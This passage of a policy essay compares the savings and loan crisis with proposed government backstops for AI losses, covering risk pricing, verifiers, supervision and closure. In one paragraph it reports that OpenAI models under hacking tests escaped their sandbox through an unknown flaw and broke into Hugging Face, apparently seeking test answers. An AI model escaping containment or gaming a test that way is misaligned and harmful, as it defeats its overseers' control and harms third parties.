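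The two sums also cover different thrifts. The Commission's estimate covered the 415 that were insolvent at the end of 1982. The accounts cover 1,043 failures, including thrifts that were solvent in 1983 and others that did not yet exist. Closing the 415 would not have prevented all of these failures, though it would have removed rivals that were bidding up deposit rates and financing surplus buildings. Some of the 415 also recovered without being closed.

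The rest is the extra loss at thrifts that should have closed, and gambling explains only part of it. These thrifts still had to pay staff and run branches. Inexperienced managers made bad loans without intending to gamble. An honest manager in Dallas who lent carefully in 1984 could still lose heavily after 1986, when oil and property prices fell. If regulators had closed the manager's thrift in 1983, another lender might have made the same loan and lost the same money, but the FSLIC would have paid for it only if that lender was a thrift that also failed.

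## Whether an AI loss backstop would reward risk

American insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can buy little insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Several writers have therefore proposed a backstop, a government promise to bear losses above a set amount.

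The savings and loan crisis suggests an argument against such a promise. It has five premises:

1. The price of the cover does not rise with the risk.
2. The protected firm can add risk after the cover begins.
3. Losses beyond the firm's own stake fall on others.
4. Supervisors cannot see the risk, or cannot restrain it.
5. The insurer has reasons to postpone stopping the firm.

All five premises were true of many thrifts by 1983. The flat premium had done little harm in earlier decades, when tight rules and valuable charters restrained owners, so the argument needs several of the premises to hold at once. The first three depend mostly on the terms of the coverage, and the last two mostly on the officials who run it.

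### Three proposals and their backers

Congress has not enacted a backstop for AI losses, but three proposals by overlapping groups of people describe what one might look like.

Gregory Allen, a former CSIS adviser who wrote the paper on the insurers' withdrawal, recommends a backstop in layers. Developers and their insurers would pay the first part of any loss (the retention). The industry as a whole would pay the next part through charges collected after a disaster, and the government would pay only for losses above that. Congress would prepare the plan but wait for a national database of AI incidents before setting the amounts. Allen also wants the law to define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and which official decides. Disputes over such definitions can last years. The drugmaker Merck and its insurers, for example, spent years in court over whether a 2017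 cyberattack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake. The nonprofit Fathom paid for Allen's paper, which also recommends licensing independent bodies to verify AI systems, an idea that Fathom developed.

Allen draws on *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers. It discusses a mutual insurer owned by the developers, bonds that pass some of the risk to investors, new liability rules and a government backstop. Insurers could sell more cover, and developers could buy more, if the government covered the largest losses. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, which are programs that act with little human oversight. AIUC's chief executive was an early employee of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). The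 other authors include people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Fathom, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon, though they do not all endorse every claim.

Allen says this report sketches about $500 million of retention and a shared pool in the low tens of billions. In the report's text, however, about $500 million and $13 billion are the sizes of the layers in American nuclear insurance, and the proportions in its diagram of an AI version are marked as illustrative. The figures are therefore what the nuclear industry accepted, and neither document works out what AI developers could afford.

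The third proposal, in Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), is older. The government would sell cover directly to developers and require them to buy it. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, and the fee would rise with the estimated risk. Trout's follow-up, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), lists AIUC as his employer. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, both nonprofits that work on AI risk, funded that research.

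The federal terrorism insurance program might already cover some AI losses, since it applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, which could presumably include attacks carried out with AI. Chinese government guidelines from March 2026 call for a national reserve to support insurance for AI and other favored technologies.

In November 2026, officials on the White House's AI task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least twelve months so that developers would report serious incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). This was the nearest recent step in Washington to a public backstop, but it would only spare developers some penalties. The government would not pay for anyone's losses.

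### What the government would charge

The two American programs that serve as models for an AI backstop price risk no better than the FSLIC did.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident. The operators of all the country's reactors together cover about the next $13 billion, with the government as a backstop. The government set its fee for this backstop by multiplying a reactor's maximum output by a fixed rate, so an operator who trained staff better or replaced worn parts sooner paid the same fee. Trout points out that because operators chose the output when they designed the plant, the fee gave them no reason to take more care afterward.

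The fees have brought the government a modest profit, which Trout and colleagues count in the program's favor. But a program that insures against rare disasters will look profitable until one happens, and the FSLIC took in more than it paid out for 45 years.

The terrorism program, which Congress created in 2002, pays part of insurers' losses after a large attack. Insurers pay nothing for this in advance, although the Treasury can recover some of the money later through surcharges on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard. Moral hazard should be worse with AI, because a developer's decisions affect both the likelihood of a disaster and its size, whereas a building's owner can spend too little on protection but has no say in whether terrorists attack.

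| Program | Basis of the charge | What lowers the bill |
|---|---|---|
| FSLIC | Deposits | Holding fewer deposits |
| Nuclear indemnity | Reactor's maximum output | Building a smaller reactor |
| Terrorism reinsurance | No charge in advance | Nothing |
| Trout's 2024 proposal | Estimated risk of each training run | Less computing power, or a lower estimate of risk |

Of the three AI proposals, only Trout's has a fee that rises with risk, and even that fee might turn out to be partly flat. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, the amount of computation in a training run adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. If the fee followed compute alone, two developers with equally large runs would pay the same, even if only one of them tested its model thoroughly. Trout mentions individual fees for each developer but gives no formula for them.

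Allen does not discuss what the government should charge for its layer of coverage. Trout and colleagues say the government could ask for premiums, security measures or more openness in return for the backstop. A flat price is therefore possible, and the research memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* explains that safer developers would then pay for part of the others' risk.

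### Adding risk after the cover begins

An AI company can add risk even faster than a thrift could, by releasing a more capable model, letting its agents act with less supervision, or dropping a safeguard that annoys customers. The memo on mandatory insurance predicts that insured developers would test less thoroughly and release sooner, but it includes no data on developers that have bought insurance.

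The technology would also change during the term of a policy, whereas a nuclear reactor has the same maximum output in its twentieth year as in its first. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year, so an insurer that set its price in January would be covering something quite different by December.

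Charging for each training run would catch some of these changes, but a company can also add risk without training anything. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models in a sealed environment, with their safety restrictions switched off. According to CSIS, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that contained them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. The danger came from how OpenAI ran the test, and a fee based on compute would have been the same however carefully OpenAI ran it.

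So the second premise holds at least as well for AI developers as it did for thrifts, but a loss backstop doesn't give a failing developer cash to gamble with, as deposit insurance did for insolvent thrifts. It pays out only after a disaster, and the money goes to victims or their insurers. Investors might still lend more readily to a company whose liability the government had limited.

### Guaranteeing debts, capping liability and reinsuring insurers

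How closely a backstop would resemble deposit insurance depends on what the government promises.

| Promise | Whom the government pays | What the company still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | Depositors of a failed thrift | Everything, but its owners lose only their stake |
| Guarantee of a developer's debts | Its lenders, if it defaults | Everything, but its owners lose only their stake |
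| Cap on a developer's liability | Victims, for damage above the cap | Nothing above the cap |
| Reinsurance of its insurer | The insurer | All damage above its policy's limit |

A government guarantee of AI developers' debts would be the closest match to deposit insurance. Suppose lenders think a developer has a one in ten chance of defaulting in any given year, and that they would lose half their money if it did. They will want roughly 5 percentage points of extra interest, or $5 billion a year on a $100 billion loan. If the government guarantees the loan, they have no reason to charge that extra interest. The riskier the company, the more it saves, and a company near failure could keep borrowing, as insolvent thrifts did.

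OpenAI briefly seemed to want such a guarantee. In early November 2025 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a federal backstop would make data centers cheaper to finance and let OpenAI and its investors borrow more (AFP, *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea*, 2025). Friar soon withdrew the remark, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

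Officials also told reporters that the administration had no plans for a financial backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren remained suspicious. A January 2026 statement from her office noted that OpenAI had also asked the White House in October 2025 to extend a semiconductor tax credit to more of the AI supply chain.

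Private companies can guarantee debts too. In July 2026 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was reportedly considering a guarantee of $250 billion of debt for an OpenAI data center campus in Ohio (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Nvidia would be risking its own money, so it would have more reason than the FSLIC did to watch the borrower. But it would also profit from selling the chips, which might make it too generous. The Bank Board had a similar conflict when it both promoted and insured thrifts.

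The three AI proposals concern damage to other people, and developers would not pay for much of that damage even without a backstop. Their contracts with business customers typically cap what they owe at twelve months of fees, with exceptions for copyright claims. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October 2026 that it is unclear how far the law holds developers responsible for what their models do. That month a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. No company can pay out more than it is worth, and Trout explains that a firm with too little money to pay for the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it, whether or not it is insured.

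A cap on liability would reduce the developer's share of the loss much further, but reinsurance would not necessarily do so. Suppose an insurer sells a developer $5 billion of cover, and the government agrees to repay most of the insurer's losses. If the developer causes $200 billion of damage, the insurer pays $5 billion and the developer still owes $195 billion. The cover may make the developer careless about damage below $5 billion, but a larger disaster could still ruin it. The nuclear law combines the two arrangements by also limiting the total that reactor operators owe.

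### One release and two developers

Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion by releasing a new model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and that the courts would hold the developer fully liable. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice what the developer would earn.

A developer worth $50 billion cannot lose more than that, so its average loss is 1 percent of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, and it does better by releasing the model. A developer worth $150 billion has an average loss of $1.5 billion, so it does better by holding the model back. A developer worth about $100 billion does equally well either way.

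If the government caps each company's liability at $500 million and pays for the rest, the average loss falls to 1 percent of $500 million, or $5 million, for both companies, and both release the model. If the government also charged a fee equal to the average damage it was taking on, the fee would be 1 percent of $199.5 billion, or about $2 billion. That is more than the release would earn, so neither company would release the model.

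| | Developer worth $50 billion | Developer worth $150 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | Gains $0.5 billion on average and releases | Loses $0.5 billion on average and refrains |
| Liability capped at $500 million, no fee | Gains $0.995 billion and releases | Gains $0.995 billion and releases |
| Same cap with a fee of about $2 billion | Loses $1 billion and refrains | Loses $1 billion and refrains |

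Without a fee, the retention would have to exceed $100 billion to stop the richer developer. A shared pool like the nuclear industry's would also fall well short. If five developers split a $13 billion layer equally, the one releasing the model would owe up to $3.1 billion including its retention, but its average loss would be only $31 million. The pool would do more to change the behavior of the other four. Each would lose $26 million on average from a release that earned it nothing, giving them a reason to set rules for one another. Reactor operators did this through their own mutual insurer, which Trout and colleagues offer as a model for AI.

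The cap also makes companies less careful. Suppose $300 million of testing and repairs would cut the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Without a backstop, this lowers the richer developer's average loss by $1.35 billion and the poorer one's by $0.45 billion, so both pay for the testing and then release the model. With the cap, testing saves each of them only $4.5 million, so neither tests. With a fee that reflects the risk, testing cuts the fee from about $2 billion to about $200 million, so both test and release a much safer model.

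### Why the richest developers would change most

The thrift owners who had the least to lose took the biggest risks. In the example, the poorer developer releases the untested model whether or not there is a backstop. The cap changes that decision only for the richer developer, which has enough to lose that it would otherwise be cautious.

The FSLIC paid only after a thrift's capital was gone, so the owners of a sound thrift still stood to lose everything they had invested. With a $500 million cap on liability, the guarantor would start paying even if the developer could afford to pay $150 billion itself. For such a developer, the cap would remove much more of the incentive to be careful than deposit insurance removed from the owners of a sound thrift.

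The government could copy deposit insurance and pay victims only once the developer had nothing left. The company worth $150 billion would then lose everything in a disaster, as it would with no backstop, so it would still hold back the untested model. Victims would be better off because the government would cover the remaining $50 billion. But this would do little for a developer that wants protection from ruin, or for investors who fear losing their money. If the purpose of a backstop is to reassure them, it has to limit their losses, which weakens the developer's reason to be careful.

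### What defenders can reply

Trout and colleagues argue that the government is already the insurer of last resort, because it cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. If the developer worth $50 billion caused $200 billion of damage, Congress would probably compensate some of the victims for the other $150 billion, without having collected a fee or imposed a condition beforehand. This is a good reason to charge developers now, but a much weaker reason to cap their liability, because without a cap a rich developer would still owe most of the damage it caused.

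Another reply is that lawsuits are not the only way a disaster could hurt a developer. Customers might leave, and the government might shut the company down. A backstop would not cover these losses, which resemble a thrift's loss of its charter value. If the developer worth $150 billion expected a disaster to destroy two thirds of its value, it would hold back the untested model even with the cap. No one knows how much value a real developer would lose.

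Competition can make a cap matter less. Trout describes AI companies as racing for market share. Suppose holding back would let a rival take $700 million of the richer developer's existing profits. Releasing the untested model is then worth $1.7 billion to the developer, more than its average loss of $1.5 billion, so it would release the model even without a cap. A $2 billion fee would still stop it.

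The example also leaves out the people who would use the model. If they would gain $3 billion from it, the release is worth $4 billion in total against average damage of $2 billion, so it would be worthwhile even without the testing. The fee would prevent the release unless the developer could charge its users more. Allen and AIUC both stress benefits of this kind. AIUC estimates that poor insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion of output over ten years, based on adjusting one input to an International Monetary Fund forecast. Benefits on that scale may justify a subsidy, but a free or flat-rate backstop is a poor way to provide one because it gives the most to the developers that take the most risk.

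Allen adds that the backstop would cost nothing if AI turns out to be insurable, since it would never have to pay. That is true only if promising a backstop does not change what developers do. A supporter of the higher deposit insurance limit made the same assumption in 1980.

### Who could estimate the 1 percent

The case for a risk-priced fee depends on someone knowing the chance of disaster. In the example, the untested release is worth stopping only if that chance is above 0.5 percent. No AI disaster on this scale has happened, so there is no record to show whether the chance is 0.3 percent or 0.7 percent.

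Trout would ask experts, including the developers, and pay them according to a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share predicted to give it)

Suppose the experts predict that 20 percent of them will choose "about 1 percent" and 80 percent will choose "about 0.1 percent". If 35 percent actually choose the first answer and 65 percent the second, the first scores ln(35 ÷ 20), or 0.56, and the second scores −0.21. People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect, so each expert has a reason to answer honestly.

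Developers have a much stronger reason to lie, because a lower estimate could save them a billion dollars or more. Trout suggests either much larger rewards or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Under the second option, developers could still exaggerate the danger of their rivals' models, so Trout wants most of the experts to be independent. The survey could then collect honest opinions, but the experts could still all be wrong.

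Investors might produce a better estimate, since they would lose money by being wrong. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined AI disaster occurs. The proposal assumes an average loss of 2 percent a year but calls the true probability highly uncertain. Partly for that reason, developers would pay 10 to 14 percent a year, five to seven times the expected loss. The proposal projects that the first bonds would cover at most $500 million. The price of that much cover would help show how often disasters happen, but would reveal little about whether the worst one would cost $20 billion or $200 billion.

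The government has information that investors lack. Trout and colleagues suggest that it share summary results from classified tests of how much models help with cyberattacks or weapons. Another article from AI Frontiers proposes adapting the terrorism program's yearly data call, which combines war-gaming with insurance underwriting.

A fee can improve behavior even if it is based on a poor estimate. Suppose the experts recognize that testing makes the model ten times safer but estimate both probabilities at a quarter of their true values. The fee would be about $500 million without testing and $50 million with it. The developer would save $450 million by spending $300 million, so it would test. But if no such testing were available, the $500 million fee would be too low to stop the release.

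## Whether an AI backstop would repeat the failures of supervision and closure

A risk-based fee does little unless someone checks what a developer does after paying it. The argument against a backstop assumes that supervisors cannot see or restrain the risk, and that the insurer has reasons to delay stopping the firm. Thrift supervisors had strong legal powers but often used them too late, and the officials who test AI models in late 2026 have almost no legal powers.

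### The federal AI standards center

The U.S. government tests advanced models through a small center in the Commerce Department. In 2026 the administration changed the center's name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million and estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overhead, so $15 million would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for computing. The center's British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. When OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in 2026,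 they credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none.

The president's 2027 budget asks for $27 million for the center. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give the center a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but House rules held its funding to $20 million.

Even with more money, the center would struggle to hire. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $195,000, and FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the federal cap. That gap is far wider than in 1984, when a thrift examiner could earn 31 percent more by moving to the FDIC. But the Bank Board had more than 3,000 thrifts to watch, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Transformer also describes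 the center's staff as some of the best technical talent in Washington.

Lack of authority is probably a bigger obstacle than lack of staff, because no company or agency has to act on what the center finds. Thrift examiners had a similar problem with bad loans until 1987. The center could at least embarrass a developer by publishing its results, but in June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing them. Reports of this prompted the Office of Senator Budd (2026) to write to two White House officials.

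The center also lacks independence. Thrifts owned the Home Loan Banks that supervised them, while the pressure on the center comes mainly from politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and in November the center still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration also planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear officials will soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center's parent department exists to promote economic growth, which gives it a conflict like the Bank Board's.

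### Voluntary audits and state laws

On 29 September 2026 the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In early December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and to try to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

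The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, in the White House's words, the controls are supposed to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". The aim is sensible after the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, but the pledges are voluntary, each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. As of November the administration had not explained how it would check compliance.

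Illinois and New York go further by requiring frontier developers to obtain outside audits. According to CSIS, neither state licenses the auditors, sets standards for their independence or gives the results any legal effect, so a developer could receive a damning audit and carry on as before. Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, much faster than thrift examiners' reports moved in the 1980s.

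Other states are licensing the auditors themselves. Connecticut will license up to five "independent verification organizations" in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and courts will give weight to their findings. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law providing for state-certified verifiers and another creating a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. California must begin certifying verifiers by January 2028, so its system will not exist for another year.

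The most ambitious plan is a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would give the center $100 million a year and have it license verifiers. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would need a licensed verifier within a year and a new review every six months. The verifier would see unredacted documents and report any serious weakness in the developer's controls. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, a little over a third of what the hypothetical release in the previous section earned.

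Under this draft, verifiers could see far more than the center can now, but Transformer notes that developers would not have to carry out their recommendations. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating model development, which might override the audit rules in Illinois and New York. Most Democrats objected to that ban, and the full draft has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

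### Who chooses the verifier

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them and could shop around for a good rating. Weil expects developers to shop for lenient verifiers in the same way.

Allen replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public license. Connecticut's law and a pending Ohio bill would bar a verifier's staff from owning shares in, or working for, the companies they check. The Ohio bill would cancel the legal protection of any developer that had misled its verifier. Allen adds that an insurer relying on a verifier's report would still have a reason to check the report, because its own money would be at stake.

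These rules deal with the crudest conflicts of interest, but a verifier would still want to keep its customers. If five verifiers served six developers, most would have only one customer and could lose all their income by writing a harsh report. A ban on working for the developer would also need to cover later jobs. Jack Atchison, for example, led the audit of Lincoln Savings and then took a job there.

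Who pays the verifier may matter less than who chooses it. Thrifts also paid for their examinations, but they could not pick their examiners. They could, however, switch between state and federal charters, and the threat of switching led California to loosen its rules. Developers that could switch verifiers would have similar leverage. Weil's objection would be much weaker if the licensing agency assigned a verifier to each developer and rotated them.

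Allen's point about insurers is weaker for the extreme losses that a backstop would cover. An insurer has no money at stake in the part of a loss that the government pays, so it has little reason to question a reassuring report about catastrophic risk.

Outside investigators can also depend on a developer for their tools. The nonprofit METR investigated how OpenAI's models came to break into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. METR may have been rigorous, but an inquiry on this scale is expensive to conduct independently. The center's entire annual funding would pay for about 37 of them.

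### What it would mean to close an AI developer

When regulators closed a thrift, they usually sold it or paid off the depositors, and few customers lost anything. For an AI developer, closure could mean stopping a training run, withdrawing a model or ending the government's cover.

Stopping a training run would disrupt the fewest people because nobody is using the model yet. But officials would have to judge the danger of an unfinished model, and the developer would lose what it had already spent. Officials could test a finished model before ordering its withdrawal, but by then thousands of businesses might depend on it. A sudden withdrawal could hurt many of them at once, the kind of loss that worries insurers. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people could keep running it after a withdrawal.

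The government has shown that it can act quickly. In 2026 the administration used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. That was faster than the Bank Board's response at Lincoln, where it waited two years after its examiners recommended a takeover. But officials had no rule for when to block a model or when to let it return. According to Transformer, the Anthropic decision came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The center had tested the model days earlier, but its results apparently mattered little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

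The government could also end a developer's cover. Unless the law made cover compulsory, the developer could keep operating without it, and its existing models could still cause harm. Ending a whole program may be even harder. Congress has renewed the terrorism insurance program four times, although no attack has triggered it. The program expires at the end of 2027, and Hemenway (2026) reports in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* that insurers are already lobbying for another renewal.

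### The missing measure

Thrift regulators had a numerical measure, capital, for deciding when to act. The Bank Board made thrifts' capital look higher than it was, but outsiders could recalculate it and show what the Board had done.

There is no comparable figure for AI. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a RAND report on losing control of AI systems, which found that governments "lack a common framework to analyse and respond" to such risks. Progress is piecemeal. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks developed with CAISSI.

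In the terrorism program's data call, which Carpenter and colleagues want to adapt for AI, insurers estimate their losses from an imagined attack. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. The terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so a similar exercise for AI would be cheap. It would help Congress decide how large a backstop to offer, but officials would still not know how likely a disaster was, because insurers estimate only what it would cost.

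*Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes a legal trigger that Anthropic has proposed. The draft bill would let the government block a model's release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. As reported, the draft specifies the size of the harm but not how likely it must be. It is unclear whether a 1 percent chance of $200 billion in damage would count as an imminent risk, and a developer's lawyers would argue that it did not.

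A capital rule applies to failing firms, but a trigger based on what a model can do would most likely apply to the industry's leaders, which have the most customers and political allies. Regulators who closed a thrift could point to money its bad loans had already lost, but officials who block a model cannot prove that it would have hurt anyone.

### Reasons to delay

This uncertainty strengthens the motive for delay that Edward Kane saw in thrift regulators. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, an official who allows it has a 99 percent chance of looking right, while one who blocks it faces immediate complaints.

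Competition with China adds to this pressure. International Business Times' *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (2026) describes the White House AI task force as more concerned with American dominance than with regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the accord's launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Blocking a dangerous American model would achieve less if a Chinese company would soon release an equally dangerous one, but an accident in an American laboratory would do the same harm whether or not a rival might have had one too.

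Officials may also think a developer is too important to stop. The FSLIC could have closed almost any single thrift without much public harm, but the number of insolvent thrifts overwhelmed it. In AI, the problem would be that a few firms are large and many others rely on them.

A lack of reserves would matter less for an AI backstop than it did for deposit insurance in the 1980s. The FSLIC had to find cash for depositors whenever it closed a thrift, while the government can block a model without paying anyone. Reserves would still matter after a disaster. Under Allen's plan, the industry would pay its share through charges collected afterward, so the government would need developers' earnings and have a reason to let them keep operating, including the one that had caused the damage. Developers could instead pay into a fund in advance.

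The task force has already offered developers some leniency. It called for limiting their liability only a month after warning them that they had to report and fix security incidents, as Eastland reported. Aviation is a good precedent, since pilots and controllers report tens of thousands of near misses a year, partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. But if the protection for AI developers covers the dangerous conduct as well as the report, it will resemble the 1988 agreement in which the Bank Board overlooked Lincoln's past violations.

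### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government power to block risky training. Frontier developers would also face mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside their offices. They would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

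This would give supervisors the access and authority they now lack. The waiting period resembles the limit on thrifts' growth, which was fairly easy to enforce, but officials would still have to decide what counted as a "much stronger" model. The power to block training would not remove their motives for delay. The Bank Board had the power to take over Lincoln long before it did so. The law would have to state when officials must act and make them justify any exception, as Congress did for failing banks in 1991.

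Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself. A large developer can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and Anthropic is one of the largest, so some suspicion is reasonable. But the thrift industry used its influence to weaken its supervisors, while Amodei wants stronger ones. His rules would apply to Anthropic because it builds some of the most capable models. Congress could also exempt smaller companies, as the federal draft does with its $500 million revenue threshold.

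Rules that protected incumbents might have one safety benefit. If Michael Keeley's argument about charter value applies to AI, developers with large protected profits would take more care not to lose them. But users would pay higher prices, and the industry would have a few dominant firms that the government would find even harder to stop.

### Inspection as a condition of cover

A backstop could give supervisors the authority they lack. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government indemnified reactor operators it had licensed, and the license subjected them to inspections and safety rules. If AI developers want protection from extreme losses, the government could demand similar inspections in return.

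Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm when insurers' inspections and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. For frontier AI, he recommends compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably from a single insurer that the developers own together. Such an insurer sounds like the thrift-owned Home Loan Banks, but its owners would pay for one another's disasters, whereas thrifts left most of one another's losses to the FSLIC and the taxpayer. Credit unions, which monitored one another, may be a closer comparison.

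The FSLIC's insurance came with inspections too, so attaching conditions to cover helps only if officials are willing to withhold it. Refusing cover is easier before a firm starts than after it has customers. The government could therefore cover one model at a time, and let the cover lapse whenever the developer made a major change or an inspection fell due. If the law also banned operating a model without cover, the model would come off the market when officials did nothing, whereas an insolvent thrift in 1983 stayed open. But slow officials would also hold up harmless and useful models, and developers would press them to approve everything.

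Defenders of a backstop point out that the government may end up paying after a disaster even without one. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting such help. Carpenter and colleagues count avoiding improvised bailouts among the benefits of the terrorism program.

The effect on developers depends on whom Congress rescues. If Congress pays victims only for the damage the developer cannot cover, the owners still lose everything, so expecting this help gives them no reason to be less careful. If Congress also saves the developer because hospitals and banks rely on its models, the owners may keep part of their stake. Thrift shareholders often kept part of theirs until 1989, and Sharma's study suggests that this prospect made them somewhat less careful.

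A written backstop could state in advance that the developer's owners lose everything before the government pays. Without one, Congress would settle the terms during an emergency, when it would most need the developer's cooperation. Written terms might not hold, though, since regulators often protected thrift deposits above the legal limit.

### The five premises compared

The outlook for AI in this table is based on the proposals and laws of late 2026.

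| Premise | Thrifts in the 1980s | A backstop for AI losses | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price does not rise with risk | True: every thrift paid the same rate | Likely: of the three proposals, only Trout's 2024 plan has a risk-based fee | A fee for each model that falls when outside tests show lower risk |
| The firm can add risk after the cover begins | True, especially after the laws of 1980 and 1982 | Almost certain: developers change models and safeguards within months | Cover for a named model and use, which lapses after a major change |
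| Losses beyond the firm's stake fall on others | True once a thrift's capital was gone | True even without a backstop, and much worse with a low cap on liability | No cap: the government pays victims only after the owners have lost everything |
| Supervisors cannot see or cannot restrain the risk | Partly true: examiners often found the problems, but their superiors did not act | Likely: the federal center cannot compel anyone, and the accord's audits are voluntary | Verifiers whom the government assigns, with power to require repairs |
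| The insurer has reasons to postpone stopping the firm | True: the FSLIC had too little money, and officials gained by waiting | Likely, mainly because of rivalry with China and reliance on a few firms | Cover that ends unless officials renew it, with triggers set in law and money collected in advance |
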